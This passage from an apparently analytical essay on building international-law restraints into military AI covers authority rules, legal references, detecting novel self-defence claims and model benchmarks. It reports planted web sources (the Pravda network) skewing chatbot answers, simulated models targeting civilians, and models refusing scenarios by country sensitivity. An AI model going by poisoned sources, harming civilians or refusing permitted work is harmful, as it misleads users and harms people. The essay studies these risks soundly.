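| Libya, 19 March 2011 | Permitted, 2 days before | Silent | Silent | Silent | Permitted, 7 years later |
| Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Silent | Forbidden, 6 days later | Silent | Forbidden, already published | Forbidden, already published |
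| Venezuela, 3 January 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbidden, already published | Forbidden, already published |
| Iran, 28 February 2026 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Forbidden, already published | Forbidden, already published |

The answers for the Court are mostly predictions. In *Nicaragua* it rejected force as a way to ensure respect for human rights, which counts against the Kosovo campaign. It has never decided whether an old Council authorization can revive, as the United States and Britain argued over Iraq, or how far an authorization like the one for Libya extends. It also issued an order on Ukraine 20 days after the invasion.

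The expert answers rely on the International Law Association's 2018 report, so an AI could not have used them in the first three cases. This matters most for Iraq, because no authority in the table had given an answer when the invasion began. The answer on Iran is less certain than the one on Venezuela, because proof that Iran was about to attack would bring the case within a dispute that the report leaves open. With such proof, the AI should have escalated the case.

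The regional column records only valid permissions. NATO's approval of the Kosovo campaign does not count, because Yugoslavia had not consented in advance. A designer who gave NATO more weight would change the Kosovo entry to "permitted".

The Council was silent in five of the six cases, but the AI could still have reached an answer in three of them. Under the rule that requires a resolution unless the government claims self-defence or an invitation, the AI would have refused to help in Kosovo, Iraq and Venezuela. The rule would not have settled Ukraine or Iran, because Russia and the United States claimed self-defence.

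Six hand-picked cases cannot show how often each authority answers. Permanent members of the Council used force in all six, so the table is a poor guide to how the Council treats wars between smaller states. Even if the six were a random sample, an authority that was silent in five of them could have a true rate of silence anywhere from about 36 percent to more than 99 percent (95 percent confidence interval). The cases can still disprove a general claim, such as that the Assembly will answer whenever the Council does not.

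The Court and the experts agree in all four cases where both give an answer. This agreement is less reassuring because the experts based their texts partly on the Court's judgments.

### Ukraine's first day

A restraint must also allow a country to defend itself. Suppose that Ukrainian commanders had asked an AI on the morning of 24 February 2022 to plan strikes on the Russian columns crossing the border. The authorities would have led to different results:

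- If the AI always needed Council authorization, it would have refused, and Russia could have vetoed any resolution that changed the answer. With an exception for self-defence, it could have helped once it had evidence of the attack.
- If the AI needed the Assembly's support, it would have waited six days. If it treated Assembly findings only as stop signals, it could have helped at once.
- If the AI needed approval from a defence alliance, it would have refused, because Ukraine did not belong to one.
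- Under the Court's case law and the expert texts, the AI could have helped immediately with necessary and proportionate strikes, since an invasion by a regular army is an armed attack.

Russia also invoked self-defence that day, so an AI that accepted either government's word would have helped both sides. The Ukrainian system could have relied on its own sensors, which would have shown Russian forces crossing the border. It would also have needed to read later rulings carefully. On 16 March the Court ordered Russia to suspend its operations and told both states not to aggravate the dispute. If the Ukrainian system had treated the second instruction as a ban on resisting, it would have helped Russia.

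Even the Assembly's six days would have been too slow for Venezuela, since Maduro was already in New York when the Council met. Only rules in place before the raid could have allowed a Venezuelan AI to help in time.

Iran's response shows why a right to defend does not cover every target. Iran had a right to respond to the American and Israeli attack, and it claimed self-defence under Article 51, as L'Orient Today reports. But in a statement to the Conference on Disarmament (2026), it declared all American bases legitimate targets, including the many in other countries. Bahrain later counted 808 Iranian missiles and drones fired at it, and said they were deliberately aimed at civilian facilities and residential areas.

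Under the Assembly's Definition, a state that lets another launch aggression from its territory also commits aggression. An Iranian AI would therefore have needed evidence on whether each host state had done so. Kuwait later said it had not allowed anyone to use its territory to attack another country. The AI should have refused to target homes at any time and escalated requests to strike bases whose role was uncertain. After the Council's finding of 11 March, it should have refused further attacks on those states' territory.

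### Any one, all, or a ranked order

A designer can combine the authorities in several ways. Under one rule, the AI helps if at least one authority permits the operation, refuses if none permits it and at least one forbids it, and escalates if all are silent. A stricter rule requires all five to agree. A third requires agreement only among the authorities that have given an answer. A fourth ranks the authorities, and the AI follows the highest one that has given an answer.

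The table below counts the six cases using all the answers in the comparison above. The ranking puts the Council first, followed by the Assembly, the Court, regional organizations and the expert texts. The last column shows what the result for Kosovo would be if NATO's approval counted as valid permission.

| Combination | Permits | Blocks | Leaves open | Kosovo if NATO's approval counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
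| Any one permission is enough | 1 | 5 | 0 | Permitted |
| All five must agree | 0 | 0 | 6 | Left open |
| All that answer must agree | 1 | 5 | 0 | Left open |
| Ranked order | 1 | 5 | 0 | Blocked |

Requiring all five to agree is unworkable because it leaves every case to the reviewers, so Ukraine's AI would have had to wait for them on the first day of the invasion. The other three rules would have let Ukraine defend itself at once, provided the AI treated missing permissions as silence.

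Those three rules give identical counts because no authority in the comparison permits an operation that another forbids. They would have done worse with only the answers available when force began, because each would have left Iraq open instead of blocking it. A designer today could, however, load the 2018 report before the next such war.

The rules treat NATO's approval of the Kosovo campaign differently. If any permission is enough, a government needs to influence only the weakest authority on the list. If every authority that answers must agree, disagreements go to human reviewers. This makes it harder to exploit one friendly organization, but it also lets one hostile organization delay a lawful operation. A ranked order resolves disagreements without reviewers, but the result then depends on how the designer ranks the authorities. For example, moving regional organizations above the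 Court would permit the Kosovo campaign.

If the authorities are ranked, the AI also has to check that the highest one has answered the question at hand. Resolution 2817 came from the highest authority in this ranking and condemned Iran. An American AI that took the resolution to cover the whole war would have stopped there and never reached the Court's case law against the attack.

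## Keeping the legal reference up to date

In the comparison of six wars, the most useful answers came from rules that existed before the fighting began. Those rules can change while an AI is in service, so a designer has to decide which version the AI follows. A *fixed reference* ties the AI to a legal text or body of law as it stood on a stated date, while a *moving reference* ties it to the law as it stands when the AI acts.

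If the legal reference is fixed, after some years the AI may refuse operations that have become lawful, or help with ones that have become unlawful. Updating the reference as the law changes avoids this. But states, including those the AI should restrain, make international law partly through their own conduct, so a government that cannot change its AI could try to change the law.

### How the law on force changes

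Formally changing the UN Charter requires an amendment, which two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must adopt and ratify. States have amended the Charter only a few times, and never to alter the ban on force or the right of self-defence. But one amendment, in force since 1965, enlarged the Council and raised the number of votes required for a decision from seven to nine. An AI tied to the 1945 text would accept an authorization that only seven members had supported.

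States can also change what the Charter means without amending it. Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention gives weight to later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what a treaty means. For example, Security Council members have not treated a permanent member's abstention as a veto since the 1940s, although the Charter requires the permanent members' "concurring votes", which seems to mean that each must vote yes. The International Court of Justice accepted the Council's practice in 1971. China and Russia abstained on the 2011 resolution authorizing force in Libya, so an AI that had the current text but ignored the practice would have considered the authorization void.

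*Treaty-Following AI* calls the treaty text its agents would follow "stable" and "certified". Certification makes it harder to substitute a forged text, but the meaning of a genuine text can change even if its wording doesn't.

Practice on self-defence is harder to interpret than practice on voting because states disagree about it. The Vienna Convention requires agreement among the parties, and the Charter has 193 parties. Silence can count as acceptance if the circumstances call for a reaction, but a government may keep quiet because it missed the issue or does not want to offend an ally.

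Customary law on force exists alongside the Charter, and changes when states generally follow a new practice and accept it as law. Breaking a rule does not change it. In *Nicaragua*, the Court reasoned that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by claiming an exception within it, even if the exception does not fit. It added that reliance on a new exception could change custom if other states shared it in principle.

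Most lawyers also class the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm, which only another peremptory norm can replace. A designer can therefore make the ban a permanent part of the reference with little risk that it will become obsolete. The law on exceptions is much less settled, especially on what counts as an armed attack.

### Armed groups before and after 2001

On 1 October 1985, Israeli aircraft bombed the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis. Israel argued that Tunisia had let the group use its territory to plan attacks. The Security Council voted 14 to 0, with the United States abstaining, to condemn the raid as "armed aggression".

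Governments' reactions changed after al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. The next day the Council recognized the right of self-defence in a resolution condemning the attacks, and NATO's members prepared to treat them as an attack on the whole alliance. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October, and few governments objected. The Court's rulings of 2004 and 2005 cast doubt on the right to use force in self-defence against armed groups, but from 2014 several governments claimed that right in Syria.

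Suppose a government wants to strike an armed group in a country that neither sent the group nor agreed to the strike. With a fixed reference, the AI's answer depends on the date:

| Date of the reference | Most recent major evidence | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 1986 | The Council's condemnation of the raid near Tunis | Refuse |
| 1 January 2002 | Broad support for the war in Afghanistan | Proceed if necessary and proportionate |
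| 1 January 2006 | The Court's rulings of 2004 and 2005 | Escalate |
| 1 January 2019 | Article 51 letters on Syria; the International Law Association's report | Escalate, with more evidence for the strike |

These results are inferences, and the one for 2002 is the least certain. Afghanistan's Taliban government had sheltered al-Qaeda, so some lawyers saw the war as defence against a state that shared responsibility for the attacks. Even so, the law did not move steadily in one direction. A designer who froze the reference in the months after September 2001 would have kept a reading that the Court soon put in doubt.

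A moving reference would have followed each of these turns, but it creates a feedback loop. A state that strikes a group in Syria sends the Council an Article 51 letter. If the AI counts that letter as practice, the next strike will be slightly easier to justify and will produce another letter. A government could start the loop by planning the first strikes without AI. The written record also favours states that use force, because Article 51 requires them to report to the Council but doesn't require anyone to object.

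An AI could weaken the loop by reassessing state practice without counting the deploying state and its partners in the same campaign, much as it could recount a regional organization's vote. If the new reading then lacks support, the AI keeps the old one. This departs from the Vienna Convention, under which every party's practice counts, and it may discard the experience of the states that face such attacks most often. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a restraint, since the government can still show the excluded evidence to human reviewers.

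### OpenAI's contract with the Department of War

A dispute over fixed and moving references has already arisen in a contract for military AI. In February 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified work to the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The department had just broken with Anthropic over limits on military use. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes the main clause, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements" and established safety protocols.

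The clause forbids using the system to independently direct autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. It also cites Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomous weapons, for the rule that such weapons must undergo rigorous testing. The citation includes the directive's date, 25 January 2023.

OpenAI believed that it had negotiated a fixed legal reference. It said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the department would have to follow those standards even if the government later changed the law or its policies. When someone on X asked what "applicable law" meant, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, replied that the company intended "the law applicable at the time the contract is signed".

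Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that the contract's published wording refers to the law as it changes over time. "Lawful purposes" has no date attached, and lawyers who want to freeze the law normally write an express freezing clause, a device found mainly in international investment agreements. The ban on directing weapons applies only where law or policy requires human control, so it would cover less if the department relaxed its policy. They read the sentence about Directive 3000.09 as a description of the directive, not as making it a term of the contract.

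They also rely on Supreme Court cases. In 1871 a railroad gave a couple named Mottley free lifetime passes to settle an injury claim. Congress banned free passes in 1906, and the Court held in 1911 that the railroad no longer had to honour them. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), savings banks had agreed to obey "all applicable statutes". According to Howard and Versweyveld, the Court took this phrase to include statutes passed later.

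The argument from the wording is stronger than the argument from these cases. Later laws took something away from the Mottleys and the banks, whereas OpenAI's critics fear that later law or policy will permit more uses. A supplier and a government can agree on narrower uses than a new law allows without breaking that law, so the cases do not show that a fixed restriction is impossible. Howard and Versweyveld doubt that even an express freezing clause would be enforceable, because the government is generally not liable for the effect of its public acts on its own contracts. In *Winstar* the Court did hold the government liable for breaking its promises, but damages awarded years later would not have restrained an AI in the meantime.

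OpenAI's best reply is that the clause cites a dated version of the directive. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, written by anonymous readers who consulted an expert in national security law, acknowledges that reply but points out that other parts of the clause have no date, so a change in the law could leave the contract contradicting itself. The most natural reading may be that the testing rule stays fixed while the rule on human control follows department policy. The department could then change the rule on human control, the more important of the two, whenever it likes by rewriting its policies.

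The department also had little apparent reason to accept frozen standards. Its policy already required suppliers to allow "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, and the order implied that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

### What changed after the contract

On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording on domestic surveillance. The new text again opens with "applicable laws", but adds that the department understands the limit to cover deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. A prohibition spelled out this way depends less on later law. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the parties had agreed to the change but had not yet signed it. The addition did not change the clause on weapons.

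Three months later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered the department to update Directive 3000.09, the policy that the contract cites, within 90 days and to review it every year. Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned that a rushed revision with weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The revision was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for a limited update. No new version appears to be public. If a new version loosens the rules on human control, it will probably also loosen the undated part of OpenAI's contract.

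Outsiders have had trouble establishing which version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract is in force. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. One document, labelled P00003, updates OpenAI's earlier prototype contract and contains the department's request for fewer refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a government lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says it is a draft containing language the company rejected. If it were similarly unclear which version of an AI's legal reference was in force, it would be impossible to tell whether the AI had followed its rules on a given day.

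The published wording does not specifically address the decision to go to war. If "lawful purposes" covers that decision, the department would presumably apply the national interpretation of the law, and fixing a date would not change who interprets it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the June memorandum also does not settle who decides what is lawful.

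### Training dates, retrieval and planted sources

A language model is trained on text collected up to a certain date and has no later information unless someone supplies it. Training therefore unintentionally creates a fixed legal reference. The date of that reference is imprecise, because people write about an event for years, and the training text includes only the first few months of commentary on recent events. A model trained in the summer of 2026 would have no record that the Council had since extended the mandate of the force in Haiti.

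Designers usually keep the legal reference up to date through retrieval. The system searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before it answers. Someone can add a new resolution to the collection in minutes, without retraining the model. But the model still interprets each passage using what it learned in training, and it may rely on outdated knowledge if the search misses a relevant document.

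Replacing the model can therefore change the AI's legal judgments even if every document stays the same. A designer could guard against this by giving the model and the collection a shared version number and running the same set of invented cases before and after each change. If the answer to a case changes but the law has not, someone should find out why before the new version goes into service.

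Retrieval from the open web lets outsiders influence the answers. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in dozens of languages, published millions of articles in 2024. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of its tests. Later that year, Maxim Alyukov and colleagues reported a rate of only about 5 percent in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. They attributed the problem mainly to gaps in reliable coverage, which leave a chatbot with little else to cite.

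Newer models may resist such material better, but the explanation about gaps is worrying for the law on force, because reliable sources on a small state's view of self-defence may amount to one speech and a footnote. A few dozen planted pages could then dominate a search. An AI would be easier to mislead if, like the models Deeks and Hollis tested, it looked for customary law in general literature.

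A government can also distort the record without forging anything. It could ask ten allies to issue the same paragraph, or pay for commentary that describes a disputed reading as settled. The AI could limit this by accepting evidence of state practice only from official records, counting each government once, and storing objections next to the disputed claims. But governments often object in press statements or private meetings, so official collections miss many protests. Staff would have to find those protests and confirm them with the relevant ministries.

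### Procedures for changing the reference

Security Council decisions have to reach the AI immediately, because the Council may wait until the day before a mandate ends to extend it, as it did for Haiti. Changes in how the law is interpreted are rarely so urgent, so a designer can make them slower and harder to introduce.

One option is to give every edition of the reference a number, a date and a public list of changes, and to have the AI record which edition it used for each answer. This would prevent the kind of uncertainty that surrounds OpenAI's contract, and would require little beyond record-keeping. However, it would not prevent bad changes, and publication would show rivals exactly where the AI hesitates.

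Under a waiting period, a new reading might take effect only a year after publication, to keep a government from loosening the rules for a war it is already planning. The delay would hurt a state that faces a new kind of attack. The United States began its campaign in Afghanistan 26 days after the September 2001 attacks, and a one-year wait would have kept any AI it used on the old reading until the following autumn. The delay also wouldn't stop a government that plans its war more than a year ahead.

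A body outside the deploying state's control could approve each change of interpretation. It would not need access to military secrets because it would judge general rules, not operations. But it could deadlock or come under pressure from other governments. It would also need a deadline, since the International Law Association committee took eight years to finish its report.

In the United States, a supplier also could not install the outside body's correction if the government objected, because the June memorandum tells agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. A legislature offers a weaker check that is easier to arrange. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would write some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so the department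 could not drop them on its own.

Each version of the legal reference could expire unless someone renews it, which would force a review. The Pentagon has a similar rule. An official told Breaking Defense that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and described the changes to Directive 3000.09 as "relatively minor". The 2023 version of that directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, replaced one from November 2012, so the old policy stayed in force two months past the ten-year mark. The directive now faces yearly review, which CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* describes as its first fixed revision cycle.

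Frequent reviews keep the reference current but also give a government more chances to weaken it. The designer must also decide what happens when a version lapses. If the AI keeps running without the restraint, the government can remove the restraint by letting the version lapse, but if the AI stops working, whoever controls renewal can disarm the state by withholding it. A safer design would keep the old version in force and escalate any request that depends on a disputed part of it.

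The AI could adopt a stricter reading of the law quickly, but require a waiting period and outside approval for a more permissive one. This would make it hard for a government to weaken the restraint through its own practice. But it would also make overly cautious mistakes easy to introduce and slow to correct, and a rival might lobby for them.

It is not always obvious which changes loosen the restraint. If the law comes to let one country strike armed groups inside another, the first country's AI can do more, but the host country's AI can do less, because a state has no right of self-defence against force that is itself lawful self-defence. The designer could use the invented test cases to check each country's AI separately, and count a change as loosening if any case moved from "refuse" to "escalate" or from "escalate" to "proceed". The designer should compare each new version with the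 original as well as with the previous one, since small changes can add up to a large one that nobody approved as a whole.

In October 2001, an AI following these procedures would have relied on a reference written before the September 11 attacks. If the reference had treated the ban on striking armed groups abroad as settled, the AI would have refused to help plan the Afghan campaign. If the reference had listed the question as disputed, the AI would have escalated the request, and the reviewers could have considered the Security Council's new resolution and NATO's response before the bombing began.

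## Recognizing a new theory of self-defence

In October 2001, an AI could have sent the Afghan campaign to reviewers only if it noticed that the request raised an unsettled legal question. Governments usually present a new justification for force as ordinary self-defence, so the AI has to identify what is new without being told.

### What counts as new

A theory is novel here if the chosen authority has neither accepted nor rejected it. Novelty therefore depends on the authority and the date, and an old theory may still be novel. As O'Connell and colleagues point out, Greece complained to the United Nations about foreign support for insurgents as early as 1946. But the International Court of Justice has never clearly decided whether a state may defend itself against an armed group that no state sent. That claim is therefore still novel to an AI that follows the Court.

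A justification for force can be doubtful because of the rule, the way the rule applies, or the facts:

| What is in doubt | Example | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the rule exists | Pre-emptive self-defence, 2002 | Escalate the legal question, or refuse if the authority has rejected the rule |
| Whether an existing rule covers this kind of situation | "Unwilling or unable", Syria, 2014 | Escalate the legal question with the closest precedents |
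| Whether the facts are true | Israel's claim that Iran was about to attack, June 2025 | Ask for evidence, and escalate if it is weak |

A self-defence claim that applies a familiar rule to doubtful facts is not a new theory. Its facts need a separate check, because reviewers who are good at interpreting the UN Charter may be poor at judging satellite images.

### From pre-emption to Syria and Iran

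In its National Security Strategy of September 2002, the Bush administration claimed a right to strike first even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Under the *Caroline* formula, the need to act had to be "instant". The administration presented the change as adapting the idea of imminence to the threat from terrorists and weapons of mass destruction.

A new rule often appears as an old word with a new meaning. *New and Emerging Terminologies in Ethical AI Principles* (Kgomosotho, 2025) lists "elongated" and "expanded" imminence among the terms that came into use after the attacks of September 2001. An AI that searched only for the word "imminent" would miss the change in meaning.

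An AI that followed the Court in 2002 would have found no ruling on pre-emption and should have escalated the question. By 2007 the Institut de Droit International had found no legal basis for preventive force, so an AI that followed the Institut could have refused. Naderi (2026) still considers pre-emptive self-defence incompatible with international law.

The "unwilling or unable" doctrine lets a state strike an armed group in another country if that country will not or cannot stop the group's attacks. The United States relied on it in a letter to the Security Council on 23 September 2014, after Iraq had asked for help against Islamic State fighters based in Syria. Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* compares this letter with those from US allies. Canada also mentioned the doctrine, but Britain and France cited Iraq's request and gave little further justification. An AI that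 counted all four letters as endorsements would overstate support for the doctrine.

Lawyers disagree about whether the doctrine is a new rule. The International Law Association committee treats it as part of the old requirement of necessity, while Mexico (2025) calls it a "novel interpretation" of Article 51. Governments were also divided at an informal Council meeting in February 2021. Australia accepted the doctrine without further conditions. Austria wanted proof that the host state was harbouring or substantially supporting the group, or had lost effective control of the area. China insisted on the host state's consent. The AI should escalate the question whether the doctrine is a new rule or a new interpretation of an existing one, so it does not have to decide which it is.

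After Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Israel's foreign minister told the UN Security Council that it had acted to thwart "the threat of imminent Iranian attacks". If the outside authority the AI relies on permits force against an imminent attack, the AI must still judge whether Iran was about to attack. If the authority permits force only in response to an actual attack, the AI can refuse without examining the intelligence. After the United States struck Iran nine days later, Iran took the stricter view in a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025).

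### A procedure for detecting new theories

A designer could have the AI work through four steps:

1. It breaks the justification into its elements, such as who attacked, what they did, where the response would take place and what it is meant to achieve.
2. It matches each element with a register of claims that the authority has accepted, rejected or left open.
3. It compares several independent readings of the same justification.
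4. It refuses if the authority has rejected an essential element, and escalates if an element is open, the readings conflict or its confidence is too low. Otherwise it goes on to check the facts.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) applies a similar method to scientific claims. It splits each claim into conditions, marks the critical ones, checks whether evidence supports each condition, contradicts it, or is missing, and withholds an answer when confidence is low.

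The four conditions for self-defence that O'Connell and colleagues set out are a good starting point: an armed attack, the timing of the response, its necessity and proportionality, and a defensive purpose. The AI should also compare whole claims, because a combination can be new even if its parts are not. For example, an authority might accept that states may help an ally and that they may defend themselves against an armed group, but not have considered whether they may help an ally against an armed group.

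Much of the material for a register already exists. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) catalogues more than 400 reports of self-defence that states sent to the Council between 1945 and 2018. Users can search the catalogue by state, date and type of attacker. It would need updating, since Mexico counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 between 2021 and February 2025.

A letter shows that a government made a claim, but the register also has to record how others responded. In *Burning Ship*, Forcese collected and coded state documents on past uses of force to see how far governments relied on ideas from the law of self-defence. A language model could speed up this work. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) used one to classify UN speeches about Iraq, and the model distinguished France's warning against "unilateral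 preventive action" from Saudi Arabia's welcome for the return of weapons inspectors. People would still have to check each entry against the original document, because a model can produce an objection that no state made and outsiders can plant false sources.

The register should leave an entry open when other governments said nothing. Lewis and colleagues suggest a strong presumption, which evidence can overturn, that silence alone is not acceptance. Sometimes other governments have no letter to object to. India, for example, sent the Security Council no formal report on its strikes in Pakistan in May 2025, although its officials used the language of self-defence.

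The labels governments give their legal arguments are also unreliable. In the 1970s and 1980s, South Africa and Southern Rhodesia justified some cross-border raids as "hot pursuit", and other states gave the argument little support. Since then, as O'Connell and colleagues explain, self-defence has replaced almost every other justification for striking armed groups abroad without the host state's consent. A government could therefore reuse a failed argument under an accepted name, and the AI would detect this only by comparing the substance of the two arguments.

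### The procedure applied to a drug boat

On 2 September 2025 the United States attacked a boat in the Caribbean that it accused of carrying drugs. President Trump's report to Congress invoked self-defence and the "inability or unwillingness of some states in the region" to deal with the threat. An AI that used the Court's rulings and the 2018 International Law Association report might have analysed the claim like this:

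| Element | What the government claimed | What the register would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Drug trafficking threatens Americans | No accepted claim that smuggling is an armed attack |
| Attacker | A criminal group | Open if no state is responsible |
| Place | A boat at sea | The doctrine concerns armed groups on another state's territory |
| Failure of other states | They are unwilling or unable to act | Disputed, and no substitute for an armed attack |

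The wording is familiar, but the facts are very different from those of Syria in 2014, where Islamic State had seized cities and Iraq had asked for help. The AI should at least have escalated the request. If its authority treats the list of armed attacks in *Nicaragua* as complete, it should have refused. Just Security reports that a law professor who had argued for the doctrine was among the experts who raised concerns about this and other recent claims of self-defence.

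A designer could measure disagreement by having five models read the justification separately and counting how many of the ten possible pairs give different answers. If four models classify an element as settled and one classifies it as open, four of the ten pairs, or 40 percent, disagree. A three-to-two split gives 60 percent. The designer might escalate anything at or above 40 percent, so that a single dissenting reading is enough to trigger escalation.

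Comparing models' answers measures disagreement about law only if the models work from the same facts. Opper, a software vendor, informally polled several models on whether an attack on Iran was illegal. One answered no, but it apparently described an earlier Israeli strike. In another Opper poll, GPT-5.4 answered "maybe" because the question did not establish the facts. Agreement can also be misleading, because models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake.

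### Choosing when not to answer

*Selective prediction* lets a system decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Designers track the share of cases the system decides and its error rate on those cases. Raising the confidence the system needs before answering usually lowers the error rate but leaves more work for people.

A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for that threshold unless someone has compared it with the model's record. *Conformal prediction* does this using past cases with known answers. Suppose lawyers have labelled 99 past claims as accepted, rejected or open, and the designer wants the right answer to survive at least 90 percent of the time:

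1. The model assigns a probability to each of the three labels for every past claim.
2. For each claim, the designer subtracts the probability of the correct label from 1. A high score means the model found the right answer surprising.
3. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.7.
4. For a new claim, the AI keeps every label with a probability of at least 0.3, which is 1 minus the cutoff.

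If the only label left is "accepted" or "rejected", the AI can act on it. If several labels remain, or none, it escalates, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests for lists that are empty or too long. It would also escalate if only "open" remains, because the theory is then novel.

The 90 percent guarantee is an average over all claims, so it may not hold for new theories in particular. It also requires new claims to resemble past ones, but a new theory is by definition unlike most earlier claims, and a government can choose its arguments to suit the detector. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention without the usual statistical assumptions, in systems that learn from partial feedback. Few wars reach a court, so the law on force provides little feedback of any kind.

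An experiment on human rights cases shows that average accuracy can hide large differences between cases. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026), who works at the legal AI company JudicialMind, tested whether systems could predict from the facts of 1,000 European Court of Human Rights cases whether the court had found a violation. GPT-5.5 was hardly better than a simple method based on word frequencies at telling violations from other cases. The improvement came from choosing which cases to leave to people. A tuned system decided only 14 percent of cases and got 96.8 percent of those right, while an untuned one decided 29 percent and got 85.9 percent of those right.

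Only about a tenth of the cases had ended with the court finding no violation. For those cases, the system's accuracy guarantee failed in 46 percent of trials, while Saka's design allowed for failure in 5 percent. New theories of self-defence are probably rarer than that. Even if a detector caught all 30 new theories in a test, its true miss rate could be almost 10 percent (95 percent upper confidence bound).

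Combining the scores can introduce further errors. In one of Saka's cases, Claude Opus 4.8 correctly leaned towards a violation, with a probability of 70 percent. A formula that treated each paragraph of the facts as independent evidence combined the model's scores into a probability of 12 percent. A detector could avoid this by escalating whenever any essential element is doubtful, without combining the elements' scores.

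Confidence is also a poor guide when the sources conflict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold cannot catch a model that is confident despite contradictory evidence. It lets models answer "conflicting" but finds that they use such verdicts too rarely. The AI should therefore escalate whenever the register contains a real conflict on an essential element, however confident it is in its reading.

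### Most alarms will be false

Suppose the AI checks 1,000 requests and 10 of them rest on a new theory of self-defence. If its detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it finds 9, misses 1 and raises about 50 false alarms. Reviewers then receive about 59 requests, and only about 15 percent of them rest on a new theory.

The table changes one number at a time:

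| Change | Requests escalated | With a new theory | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 9 | 1 |
| The detector wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| The detector catches 50% instead of 90% | 55 | 5 | 5 |
| 50 requests rest on new theories instead of 10 | 93 | 45 | 5 |

Cutting false alarms reduces the reviewers' work by two thirds. But a much worse detector sends them almost as many requests as a good one, so the number of escalations is no evidence that the detector works. The designer would need to test it with invented requests, knowing in advance which ones are novel.

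These averages also assume that the detector's mistakes are independent. If all ten requests come from one campaign and rely on one legal theory, the detector may well catch all of them or none. A 90 percent catch rate could then mean that one campaign in ten gets through completely.

Saka proposes setting the threshold so that a request is escalated when the chance of a mistake is greater than the burden of a review divided by the harm of the mistake. In the original example, about 1 in 941 requests that the detector clears still rests on a new theory. By this rule, people should review every request if the harm of missing a new theory is more than 941 times the burden of a review, and the harm of helping to start an illegal war surely is.

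But that calculation assumes that reviewers catch every new theory and that waiting does no harm, and the second assumption is badly wrong for a country under missile attack. A reasonable compromise would be to escalate every planned first strike, whatever the detector finds, and rely on the detector for requests where a mistake would do less harm or delay is dangerous.

### What tests of language models have found

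No published benchmark appears to test systematically whether models can judge when a state may use force. The closest experiments concern the law on how wars may be fought, and they mostly used models that have since been replaced.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Three experts in military law wrote checklists that three language models used to grade the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 percent of the opportunities to do so, GPT-5.4 Pro in 88.5 percent and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, in 31 percent. Compressing Llama to save memory cut its score to 7.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro were two of the three graders, so they helped grade their own answers.

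Models that identified more of the relevant legal limits also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations came from failures to identify a rule. If that holds for the law on force, a detector may make most of its mistakes when breaking a justification into elements.

Refusals were a poor guide to legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, although Claude complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused one from the former Soviet Union. A detector could have the same fault and escalate cases because they involve sensitive countries, not because they raise new theories. The designer could test for this by changing the country names and seeing whether the result changes.

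*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose military actions over several turns. All three models targeted civilian objects. Llama 3.1 did so an average of 3.47 times per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 did so an average of 0.9 times. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as a crisis went on, which is a reason to repeat legal checks during a long operation.

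*ARMOR 2025* (2026) includes a question on self-defence, but it takes the correct answer from military rules of engagement. In the question, a unit has identified "hostile intent", and the model has to give the level of force that doctrine allows. A perfect score would show that the model had learned the armed forces' own rules, which may differ from an outside authority's.

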